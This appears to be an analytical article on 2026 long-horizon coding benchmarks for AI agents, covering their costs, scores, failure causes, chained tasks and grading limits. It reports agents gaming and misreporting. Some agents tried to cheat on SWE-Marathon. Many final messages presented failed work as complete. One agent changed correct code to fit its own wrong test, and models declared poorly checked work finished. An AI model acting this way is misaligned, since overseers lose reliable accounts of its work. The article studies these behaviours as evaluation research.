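| 2 weeks | 80 | $8,000 | 32 times as much |
| 17 weeks | 680 | $68,000 | 271 times as much |

An engineer at half that rate who finished in two weeks would still cost 16 times as much as the AI run. But the comparison favours the AI in some ways. It leaves out failed runs, the work of preparing 2,001 tests and the time a person would spend reviewing the result. The tests check only output, not whether anyone could maintain the new code. A customer who wants a program that doesn't exist yet also has no working copy to give the agent.

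Larger programs cost more, and one of the largest took a single run of 19 days and $2,600.

### Scores on MirrorCode

In the June paper, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, an article on the news site The Decoder. Even in failed attempts, the new program usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

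Results for individual programs give a better idea of the limit of what the models can do. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, four more had a run above 99%, and the remaining four had no run above 99%. The models struggled most with ruff, which finds faults in Python code and formats it. They also had trouble with part of a mathematics package and with a library that checks whether emails are genuine.

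The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs. But the paper, as Clark quotes it, counts pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, among the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt. Both accounts can be right if pkl was a near miss that counts as a failure under the strict rule, as gotree was.

Line counts are also a rough guide to size here. The target programs include qsv_select, which is listed at 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The count presumably covers a larger program, and the task uses just one of its commands.

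Epoch AI keeps an updated leaderboard, on which Claude Fable 5 had 64% in August 2026. It would be a mistake to read this as a gain of eight points over the 56% in the paper, because Epoch AI changed the settings:

| | June paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Programming languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
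| Token limit per run | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit per run | None | 7 days |

The leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs, which the leading models rebuild reliably. If Opus 4.7 solved all ten in the paper and every program counted equally, its 56% score there means it solved the equivalent of only four of the other 15, or 27%. By that rough calculation, the rise to 64% is more than a doubling on the harder programs, though a token limit ten times as high must account for some of it. Each of the 15 programs is worth almost seven points, so small gaps between models on the leaderboard mean little.

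A newer model is not always better at such work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model has the top score on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index, 164 to 167.

### Whether the models remembered the programs

The MirrorCode programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and compared the results with the models' scores. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the scores but did not dominate them.

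This evidence shows that a model can succeed without obvious memorisation and can fail despite it, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation raises scores. A model might remember parts of ruff and still fail because ruff is so hard, then pass an easier program only because it remembered that one. The overlaps in E2E-SWE make this a real concern, and a fairer test would use programs written after the models were trained.

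The choice of programming language offers some protection against memorization. A model that has memorized gotree would have memorized the Go code. Ada, the other usual language on the leaderboard, has far less public code, so a model working in Ada has to translate whatever it has memorized instead of copying it. The program's design carries over between languages, though, and MirrorCode is partly meant to test design.

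Another objection, from a reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, which a model can write one after another. The gotree figures lend this some support, since its 16,000 lines average fewer than 400 for each of its more than 40 commands. METR would not count 40 unrelated jobs of a few hours as one job of several weeks.

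But gotree's commands are related, since they all depend on the same code for reading, storing and printing trees. Epoch AI stresses that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program instead of translating it piece by piece. The objection may still help explain which programs are hard for the models. In a tool that tidies code, the rule for one line often affects the layout of the lines around it, so an agent can't finish the rules one at a time. The success with gotree is therefore good evidence that agents can keep a large, divisible job on track for many hours, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with an equally long job whose parts all depend on one another.

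Scores may also rise because models train on this kind of task. *ProgramGym* (2026) is about building training environments for agents that reproduce programs. A model that trains on hundreds of such tasks could score higher on MirrorCode without getting much better at writing programs that have no original to copy.

### Compilers and clones in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also from June, has more varied tasks and gives agents less time. It has 20 tasks by 11 contributors. In eight, the agent must rebuild a library or tool or move it to another programming language, and in five it must clone a well-known product. Another five are machine learning projects, and the last two are optimisation problems.

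| Task | What the agent has to produce | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | A program in Rust that turns C code into something a computer can run | 896 comparisons with the standard compiler gcc |
| Java language server | A tool in Rust that tells code editors about Java code, for example where a function is defined | 68,186 comparisons with an existing tool |
| Kubernetes port | A Rust version of a system, written in Go, that manages programs across many computers | About 3,600 tests |
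| Slack clone | A team chat service that runs on several machines | 143 tests, then an AI agent that uses the product |
| Stripe clone | A payments service | 12 tests through Stripe's own software |
| Small language model | A trained model that fits in 32 MB | How well it predicts hidden text |

The instructions describe the result and leave the method to the agent. Every task has a reference solution written by a human. Reviewers confirmed that this solution passes the tests and that an agent fails them if it does nothing. They also did a few trial runs with strong agents and read the logs to see whether failures came from the agent or from a badly written task.

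In the Slack task, the agent must build the chat service, a web page for using it, and a gateway for people who connect through IRC, an older chat system. Scoring starts with 129 tests of the service's commands, 11 of the gateway and 3 of crash handling. An AI agent then tries the product through the web page as a user would. The task's score is the lower of the two results, so a clone with a flawless server still fails if its page is unusable.

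Experts who contributed the tasks estimated that a person would need 40 to 400 hours for each, or one to ten working weeks. These estimates cover only the job described in the instructions, and building the famous product that a task is named after would take many times longer. A payments service that passes 12 tests, for example, does far less than the real Stripe, however thorough each test may be.

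The compiler task resembles an experiment at Anthropic, in which Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents build a C compiler. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini ended the experiment when progress seemed to stall and each attempt at optimisation introduced new bugs, or perhaps when spending reached about $20,000. Such an experiment shows what AI can do with a large budget and expert supervision. SWE-Marathon gives every agent the same conditions and a fixed pass mark, so the results can be compared.

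Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold, running each one five times on every task, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination solved more than 30%. In the group of runs that used the fewest tokens, 11.3% passed, compared with 8.3% in the group that used the most.

Several things kept these scores down besides the difficulty of the work. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours per task, so even the longest limit was shorter than Opus 4.7's 14-hour gotree run. The agents also were not told how much time they had. The test predates the strongest models of late 2026. The newest Claude model in it was Opus 4.8, which Claude Opus 5 has since overtaken by a wide margin on the longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30% ceiling therefore describes spring 2026 agents working under short time limits, and doesn't show that agents can't complete ten-week projects.

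Rankings are also uncertain because there are only 20 tasks. Desai and colleagues treat the 100 runs of each combination as independent, which gives an error bar of about 4.6 points either way for a score of 30%. But the five runs at each task tend to end the same way, so the uncertainty about how an agent would do on other tasks is larger, and could be as much as 10 points.

### Why the runs failed

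To find out what went wrong, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the logs of failed runs on about half of the tasks, excluding the product clones. After they set aside runs that crashed for technical reasons or left too little evidence, 526 failures remained.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
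| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent did not check its work properly | 4.0% |

Running out of time accounts for almost a third of the failures, so longer time limits would probably raise the scores, as they did on SWE-bench Pro. Attempts to cheat were frequent, but none led to a pass.

Desai and colleagues put much of the blame on poor checking, although it comes last in the table. They point out that 99.6% of the failures, whatever their main cause, showed some weakness in how the agent tested its own work. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever code fails a hidden test, a better test by the agent would have revealed the fault, so nearly every failure will look like a failure of checking.

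The agents tended to fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, failed through poor checking in 20% of its cases, five times the average. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex, more often gave up or declared the job finished too soon, which accounted for 15% of its failures. An engineer supervising these agents would need to watch for Claude confidently reporting that poorly checked work is complete, and for GPT-5.5 stopping halfway.

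Agents also get stuck repeating themselves. In one run, the agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. Among Claude Code runs, 41.9% of those with the least such repetition passed, compared with 3.2% of those with the most. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failures, so these figures don't prove that agents would succeed if they stopped repeating themselves. Repetition is still a useful warning sign because it is visible in the log while the agent is working.

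The company Proximal Labs released FrontierSWE, one of the benchmarks most similar to SWE-Marathon, in April 2026. Its 17 tasks cover five programming languages and include performance and research problems as well as building software. In a performance problem, the agent may have to make a program faster without a finished version to show when to stop. FrontierSWE also tells agents how much time they have, which is closer to how people work, since an engineer with two hours plans differently from one with ten.

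### ProgramBench and the 40-minute limit

ProgramBench sets almost the same task as MirrorCode. The agent receives a working copy of a command-line program and its documentation, and has to rebuild the program. The 200 targets range from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the programming language PHP. None of the nine models in the first evaluation fully solved any of them.

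In MirrorCode, by contrast, 17 of 25 programs had a perfect run. Program size can't fully explain the difference, because ProgramBench includes small programs too. The instructions probably matter more. MirrorCode's example tests show the agent which features count and let it measure its progress, while a ProgramBench agent has to guess which of a program's many behaviours the scoring will cover. FFmpeg's manual lists its options, but it contains only a small part of what a programmer would need to know about video formats to recreate the program.

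Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran a later test on a quarter of the ProgramBench tasks, to see whether agents do better when they can hand out work to helpers. No agent solved a task, with or without helpers. The share of tests passed looks odd at first:

| Agent, without helpers | Tests passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 23 minutes |
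| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 1.8% | 39 minutes |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 40 minutes |

Claude Opus 5 is newer than GPT-5.4, and its 1.8% score greatly understates its programming ability. The time column may explain the low score. In the run that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the limit was 40 minutes, and two of the three agents used nearly all of it on average. They were probably still building when time ran out, and an unfinished program may pass no tests. Opus 4.7 needed 21 times as long for gotree.

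That detailed run also shows how an agent can waste the time it has. Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. It spent the first 17 minutes studying the original and writing the code that all the commands would share. Then it divided 22 commands among 20 helpers and waited for all of them to report back, assuming they had two hours. Two helpers finished before the deadline stopped the other 18, leaving the main agent no time to combine or test the pieces. The program started, but it lacked several commands, including one of the most basic, and passed 92 of 440 tests. A human team could make the same mistake, however well its members wrote code.

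### Code sizes compared

Li and colleagues also compared how much code four benchmarks with long tasks require: ProgramBench, RepoZero, NL2Repo and LoopsBench. In RepoZero, an agent reconstructs Python packages in JavaScript, or C code in Rust. In NL2Repo, it builds a project from a written description alone. Tasks in LoopsBench consist of successive stages of development.

The average reference solution in these benchmarks has between 800 and 54,400 lines, depending on the benchmark and whether its makers rate the tasks as easy, medium or hard. The average SWE-bench solution changes about 33 lines, so the newer solutions are roughly 24 to 1,700 times as long. This is a much bigger increase than from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro.

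| Benchmark | Tasks in the full set | Tasks tested | Best solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| NL2Repo | 104 | 26 | 65% |
| RepoZero | 600 | 150 | 43% |
| ProgramBench | 200 | 50 | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 has the best result in the first three rows. The 65% on NL2Repo means that an agent given only a written description built 17 of 26 projects well enough to pass every test. This result complements MirrorCode because the agent had no working original to imitate. But the sample is small, so one more success would have added four points.

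Helpers made the results less predictable. On NL2Repo, they raised GPT-5.4's solve rate from 35% to 58% but lowered Kimi K3's from 58% to 46%. On the short SWE-bench tasks, which have little work to divide, Claude Opus 5's solve rate fell from 83% to 59% when the model could use helpers.

All the scores in this comparison probably understate what the models can do. Vals AI measured 97% for Claude Opus 5 on the full SWE-bench Verified set, 14 points more than Li and colleagues found on their sample without helpers. Chance could explain a few of those points but is unlikely to explain all of them. If the set-up lowers a model's score that much on fixes that take an engineer less than an hour, it may lower it far more on a program of 50,000 lines.

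## Projects built in successive steps

People keep asking for changes to a program after its first version works, and each change has to fit the existing code. Several 2026 benchmarks reproduce this by giving an agent a chain of requests for one program, where every request after the first starts from the agent's own code. The best agents pass most of the individual steps but complete a much smaller share of whole chains. Much of the gap arises because a long chain offers more chances to fail, but agents also do worse on a step when their earlier code contains a mistake.

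### How a chain differs from one long task

In a single long task, such as a product clone in SWE-Marathon, the agent sees all the requirements at the start and can rewrite anything until it submits. In a chain, it receives the fifth request only after submitting its work on the fourth. In the earlier budgeting example, an agent that knew about restaurant bills from the start would probably store cents, while one that learns of them at step 5 has to rework four steps of code.

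Benchmark makers have to decide which code each new step starts from. *EvoArena* (2026) describes a set of chains in which the reference solution replaces the agent's code after every step, so mistakes don't carry over to the next step. SWE-Chain keeps the agent's code. It has 12 chains with 155 version upgrades of Python packages, and it counts a regression whenever a test passes before an upgrade and fails after it. The conversation restarts at each upgrade, so the agent has to work out from the code what it did before.

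Later steps in a chain do not necessarily depend on earlier ones. In the chains that *EvoArena* draws from real project histories, only 29.8% of the later steps change a file that an earlier step changed. Shared files are a rough sign of dependence, since a step can call a function from an earlier step without editing it, but many of these steps probably have little to do with one another.

### Fourteen versions of Ethereum's rules

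*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark that the company Klavis AI released in November, has the hardest chains so far. It contains 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, 574 steps in all. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours, and the limits add up to 16 hours for the median chain. A chain counts as solved only if the agent passes every step.

| Kind of chain | Chains | Example | Solve rate, Claude Opus 5.5 | Solve rate, all nine models |
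|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a library | 18 | Cryptography functions in BoringSSL | 34.7% | 15.0% |
| Moving to newer technology | 13 | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 19.2% | 13.9% |
| Adding features | 18 | A client for the Tor network, over 12 releases | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Following a changing standard | 20 | A Lua interpreter, from Lua 5.1 to 5.5 | 8.8% | 2.9% |

One of the longest chains of tasks concerns Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs small programs. Every computer on the network has to execute these programs identically, and the rules change at upgrades called hard forks. The agent writes a tool in C that applies the rules to transactions, then updates it through 14 versions of the rules, from Frontier to Osaka. It has two hours per step and no internet access. At each step the scoring program rebuilds the tool and runs between 1,044 and 3,848 test cases, all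 of which the tool must pass.

The price of reading a stored value shows how the steps depend on one another. Ethereum charges a fee, measured in gas, for every operation. Under Frontier, a read cost 50 gas. The price rose to 200 at step 3 and 800 at step 7, and an agent that had written it into the code as a fixed number could edit that number each time. From step 8, a fixed number no longer works, because a read costs 2,100 gas the first time a transaction touches the value and 100 after that. The tool has to record what each transaction has read and discard the reads made in any part that fails.

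Nine models made four runs each at this chain, 36 in total:

| Step | Main changes | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Frontier | The whole system, from nothing | 15 |
| 3, Tangerine Whistle | Higher prices for reading data | 15 |
| 7, Istanbul | A new hash function and new pricing | 15 |
| 8, Berlin | Prices that depend on earlier reads | 12 |
| 11, Shanghai | Withdrawals | 11 |
| 12, Cancun | Transactions that carry bulk data | 6 |
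| 13, Prague | New cryptographic functions and a new type of transaction | 3 |
| 14, Osaka | A further signature check and a cap on gas | 6 |

More than half of the runs failed at the first step, and the number that passed then barely changed until step 8. Only three runs passed Prague, two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol, and the same three solved the chain. They took 6.4 to 7.5 of the 28 hours allowed. At least three runs failed Prague and then passed Osaka, so failing one step does not always prevent a run from passing the next. Most of the difficulty lay in building the first version and in the last three sets of rules.

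Over all 69 chains, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest solve rate, but that rate was only 18.5%, even though the model passed 56.8% of its steps. It solved 31.9% of the chains at least once in four runs. Thirty-eight of the chains were not solved by any model.

Zeng and colleagues also report that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of this difference would exist even if building on broken code had no effect, because strong models and easy chains produce long series of passes. Most of the scoring programs also repeat the tests for earlier steps, so one unrepaired bug can make an agent fail several steps even when its new work is sound. Starting each step from the reference solution would help separate these effects, but Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for later.

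In the chains about speed, a step passes only if the agent's code is faster than the reference solution. In 88.2% of the failed steps, the code was correct but too slow, which has little to do with mistakes inherited from earlier steps.

Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, whereas time was the main cause of almost a third of the failures in SWE-Marathon. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final message presented the work as complete and mentioned no problems. One agent building a mail server reversed the order of a command's arguments. The standard in the agent's folder gave the correct order, but the agent had written a test that used the wrong order and changed the code to match the test.

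### What a 98% pass rate adds up to

ViBench 2.0, which Replit released in November 2026, clearly shows how small failure rates compound. Replit sells a coding agent to people who describe the software they want in plain English, a practice known as vibe coding. In the benchmark, agents build 17 web products over 241 requests, or about 14 per product.

In ViBench 2.0, an AI agent checks each product in a browser by following written test plans and clicking through the application as a user would, according to *Partial Routing* (2026). The benchmark has 544 plans, an average of 32 per product. The strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

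If every plan had a 98% chance of passing and failures were independent, the chance of passing all 32 would be

0.98³² ≈ 52%.

An observed rate above this would suggest that failures cluster in the same builds, which leaves more builds perfect for a given pass rate on plans. At a 98% pass rate, the average build has 0.64 failed plans. If only 35% of builds contain any failures, each faulty build averages about 1.8, compared with 1.3 if failures were independent. As with gotree's tests, a single fault, such as a broken login page, could cause several plans to fail.

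However, the published figures allow only a rough comparison. The 98% and the 65% are both maximum values and may come from different models. Rounding also affects the prediction, since a true rate of 97.5% per plan would predict 44% of products and 98.5% would predict 62%. The products may also have different numbers of plans. If half had 16 plans and half had 48, the prediction would rise from 52% to 55% without any clustering.

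Over three releases, one family of models raised its share of fully working products on the public part of the benchmark from 3% to 53%. By the same formula, with 32 plans per product, this requires the success rate on individual plans to rise from about 90% to 98%. The gain matters to a customer who wants a working application, but it doesn't mean the models became many times better at each part of the job.

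Grading errors compound in the same way. If the browser agent wrongly failed one plan in 200, a perfect product would pass all 32 plans only 85% of the time.

Replit drew the benchmark's product descriptions from its customers' work, so the tasks are realistic but come from one company's customers. Replit also has a stake in the benchmark. *Partial Routing* reports that the company uses ViBench, alongside experiments on live users, to vet changes to its own agent. Georgian, which helped write the first version, is an investor in Replit, as Vaezipoor discloses in *Vibe Check*. In that first version, *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) found that seven of nine models did worse when they had to extend their own code.

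### Separating bad odds from inherited damage

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Benchmarking the Residual* whether long tasks reveal anything that matched short tasks do not. In their example, an agent that can repair a single fault 80% of the time should complete four independent repairs 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the extra failures need another explanation. A longer task may have more steps to get right, or it may contain harder steps. The agent's earlier actions may also make later steps harder, for example by leaving bugs in the code or filling the model's context with old output.

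They propose the following comparison:

1. Divide the long task into stages, each with its own test.
2. Start the same agent at each stage from a correct state, and measure its pass rate *q*.
3. Multiply the pass rates to get the expected solve rate for the whole task.
4. Let the agent attempt the whole task without interruption, and measure the observed solve rate.

The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

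Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed), where P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In the example, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its short-task results predict. A value near zero means the short tasks predict the long one well. A negative value means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it finds and repairs earlier mistakes.

Peng and colleagues reviewed published benchmarks but ran no experiment of their own. They found no benchmark that had made the full comparison with its rules fixed in advance. They conclude that falling scores on longer tasks show what users can expect from an agent but not why it fails, which leaves the question in their paper open.

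The method has some weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. Different people will divide a task into different stages, and two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs. A correct starting state can also give away part of the solution. An agent might store its data in a valid format that the next reference state doesn't use, which would make its work on one stage incompatible with the start of the next.

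Average pass rates per step can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps in Multi-step SWE. Multiplying that rate over eight steps gives an expected 1% of chains solved, but the model solved 18.5%. Later repairs can't explain the difference, because a chain counts as solved only if the model passes every step. The average combines easy chains with ones that are far too hard for the model, which is why Peng and colleagues insist on multiplying within each task before averaging. It also includes steps that started from faulty code.

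*ChainSWE* (2026) links real bug fixes that touch overlapping code, in 100 chains with 304 bugs. Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from code with correct fixes for the earlier bugs, and 36.5% when they started from code with their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so multiplying success rates across steps cannot explain the gap of 22 percentage points. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code, though some of these failures may be due to chance.

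SWE-Milestone shows an even larger gap on its 98 stages of development from seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each stage from the original developers' code, but the best score was 38% when they continued from their own code.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon (2026), turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation and never learns whether its earlier work passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains.

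If each step failed independently 5% of the time, 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains would remain intact. The agents did better because they repaired some of their mistakes before the end. Under a stricter rule, which requires every request to pass at its own step and no working test ever to break, they completed 39% of chains, close to the predicted 36%. The match may be partly luck, because the chains differ in difficulty: all ten agents completed 16% of them on the first attempt, and none completed another 16%. A prediction calculated separately for each chain would be higher than 36%, so mistakes carried over from earlier steps could account for more of the failures.

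Cuadron and Gupta compared how agents handled the same requests when starting from their own code, which contained an undetected mistake, and from the developers' code at the same point. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, even though only the tests for the new request counted. When the agents' code had passed all its tests, they did only about one point worse on it than on human code, so who had written the code made little difference.

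Checking therefore seems to matter more than writing better code in the first place. When agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to make a repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Repaired mistakes did no further harm. Asking another model to review the work is a poor substitute, since the ten models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. A test of single requests on clean code can measure how often agents make mistakes, but not the harm an unnoticed mistake does later.

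### Code that works but gets harder to change

Even code that passes its tests can be badly organised. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), released in March, measures how the quality of code changes as agents extend it. It has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. Agents start from an empty folder, choose their own design and see no tests. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, a search by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. If it scatters rules about Python throughout the first version, it has more code to rework when it adds languages at the second and fifth steps.

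One of the two measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from the cyclomatic complexity (CC) of a function, which is the number of independent paths through it and grows with every decision the code makes. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has three functions:

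| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Print the results | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Search the files | 18 | 100 | 180 |

Only the search function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 180/226, or 0.80. If the agent split that function into three with a CC of 6 each, erosion would drop to zero. The sharp limit makes the measure somewhat crude for small programs, where a single function can determine the result.

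The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
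| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding code to the program's main function instead of creating new functions, and over eight steps the main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

The comparison of levels is fairly solid. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average, and hobby projects with few users scored about as well as famous ones, so professional polish doesn't explain the difference. The comparison of growth is weaker because nobody has shown that the steps being compared involve similar amounts of work. An agent's step adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is the gap between two of up to 30 changes picked at random from the project's history.

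Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a list of bad habits to avoid. This helped at the start, but in most cases the code still got worse from step to step at about the usual rate. Erosion fell by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, but the share of solved steps also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

No agent has completed all the steps of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best in the original test, passing 28.1% of steps when only the new tests counted and 14.8% when the tests for earlier steps counted too. Agents therefore failed about half of the steps whose new tests they passed, because of faults in behaviour that earlier steps had required. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra leads the models released up to the autumn with 16.3%, or 32 steps compared with GPT-5.5's 29.

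It is less clear that untidy code causes the failures. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, half that of GPT-5.5 and below the human average, but it solves barely more steps than GPT-5.5. Its erosion is slightly higher, at 0.56. The hidden tests are a more likely obstacle, because they cover unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the description. GPT-6 Astra passes the tests of explicitly described behaviour in 69% of steps. Amazon's finding that agents build almost as well on their own verified code as on human code also suggests that messy code matters less than undetected mistakes. But those chains started from projects people had designed, and poor structure may do more harm in a program an agent has written from scratch.

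## Running and grading tasks that last for days

An agent that needs a week for a task will fail if the test ends after an hour. The limits on each run, the grading rules and the number of tasks all affect how hard a benchmark looks, especially when the tasks are long.

### Limits on money, time and tokens

According to Epoch AI, many coding benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 of AI use per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed $251 and 14 hours to rebuild gotree. At a steady rate of spending, a $10 limit would have stopped it after about half an hour.

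MirrorCode's leaderboard allows far more, up to 10 billion tokens and seven days, but these limits would still have cut short the 19-day, $2,600 run that Epoch AI reported in June.

SWE-Marathon's runs, which had time limits of 2 to 10 hours, used an average of 27.2 million tokens, about 1/370 of MirrorCode's token limit. A few very large runs raise this average. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, and the largest used 877 million.

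The models wrote only about 0.5% of those tokens. Most of the rest was repetition, because a model keeps no memory between steps and the scaffold has to resend the history of the run each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and 20 million over 200. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the tokens, at least until the scaffold replaces the older history with a summary.

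A token limit can favour one scaffold over another. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's median run used 0.4 million tokens with Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million with OpenAI's Codex. A limit of one million would have stopped more than half of the Codex runs but fewer than half of the Terminus 2 runs. The effect of a dollar limit depends on the model's price. The Decoder reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

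A fixed dollar limit also gets tighter as tasks get longer. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that when people do the work, a task twice as long costs twice as much, so a larger bill for a larger task is normal. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a $10 limit is a tenth of the cost of a one-hour fix but a 400th of the cost of a 40-hour project.

### What a larger budget buys

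Looser limits more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Pro, but steps beyond 250 seem to add almost nothing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger compute budgets than usual. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its benchmarks included SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (technical jobs done by typing commands), FrontierMath (hard mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

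| Benchmark | Usual upper limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain | Gain per doubling of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |

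McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks have little room left to rise. The last column, which divides each gain by the number of times the limit doubled, supports this only for SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench scores rose little in total because the limit increased by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit.

The flat result on SWE-bench Pro is plausible for tasks that take a person hours. The institute estimates that 250 steps use about 16 million tokens, and an agent that has not found a fix by then probably won't find one by continuing in the same way. The result is weak evidence about projects that take several weeks, which may need far more tokens just to write and test the code.

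Letting agents submit more than once helped much more. After each answer, agents were prompted to improve it or try something different. On SWE-bench Pro, this raised the share of runs with a correct answer by 12.7 points when agents weren't told whether their answers were correct, and by 16.0 points when they were. Many agents had stopped too early the first time, and most of the gain came within the first three or four submissions. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct. This could overstate the performance of an agent that found the right fix and then abandoned it, but on SWE-bench Pro the agents kept correct answers once they had them.

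The most useful token budget also grows as models improve. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period examined, but that this number has risen over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, because they solve harder tasks and are more consistent. A limit that was ample in 2025 may therefore be too low to show all the progress since then.

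An agent that is failing at a task does not usually recover by using more tokens. In SWE-Marathon, Terminus 2 had to summarise its history in 71 scored runs and passed none of them, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. The summaries may not have caused these failures, because hard tasks may lead to both long histories and failure.

### Tests, comparisons, speed limits and browser agents

A project of several days can produce hundreds of files. Nobody could read all the files from 1,300 runs, so benchmark makers automate the grading.

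Benchmarks usually grade with hidden tests, but if all the tests are hidden on a long task, the agent needs extremely detailed instructions to know what the scoring program requires. Engineers normally get feedback as they work. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore include tests that the agent can run freely, and keep a stricter set for the final score. The Kubernetes task requires at least 3,000 tests to pass and none to fail. The minimum is there because a test program that crashes at the start also reports no failures.

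Agents often trust their own tests too much. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Its tests showed 34,212 passes and no failures, so it submitted with confidence. The submission failed because the official tests also included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, which the agent's tests had let through.

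Tests that compare the agent's output with an existing program's, as in MirrorCode, can vary in strictness. Some SWE-Marathon tasks require a byte-for-byte match. Others ignore differences that don't matter. For example, the spreadsheet task accepts numbers within a millionth of the expected value, and the Java task allows for different file locations. An exact match is easier to defend as a standard, but it requires the agent to reproduce the original program's bugs.

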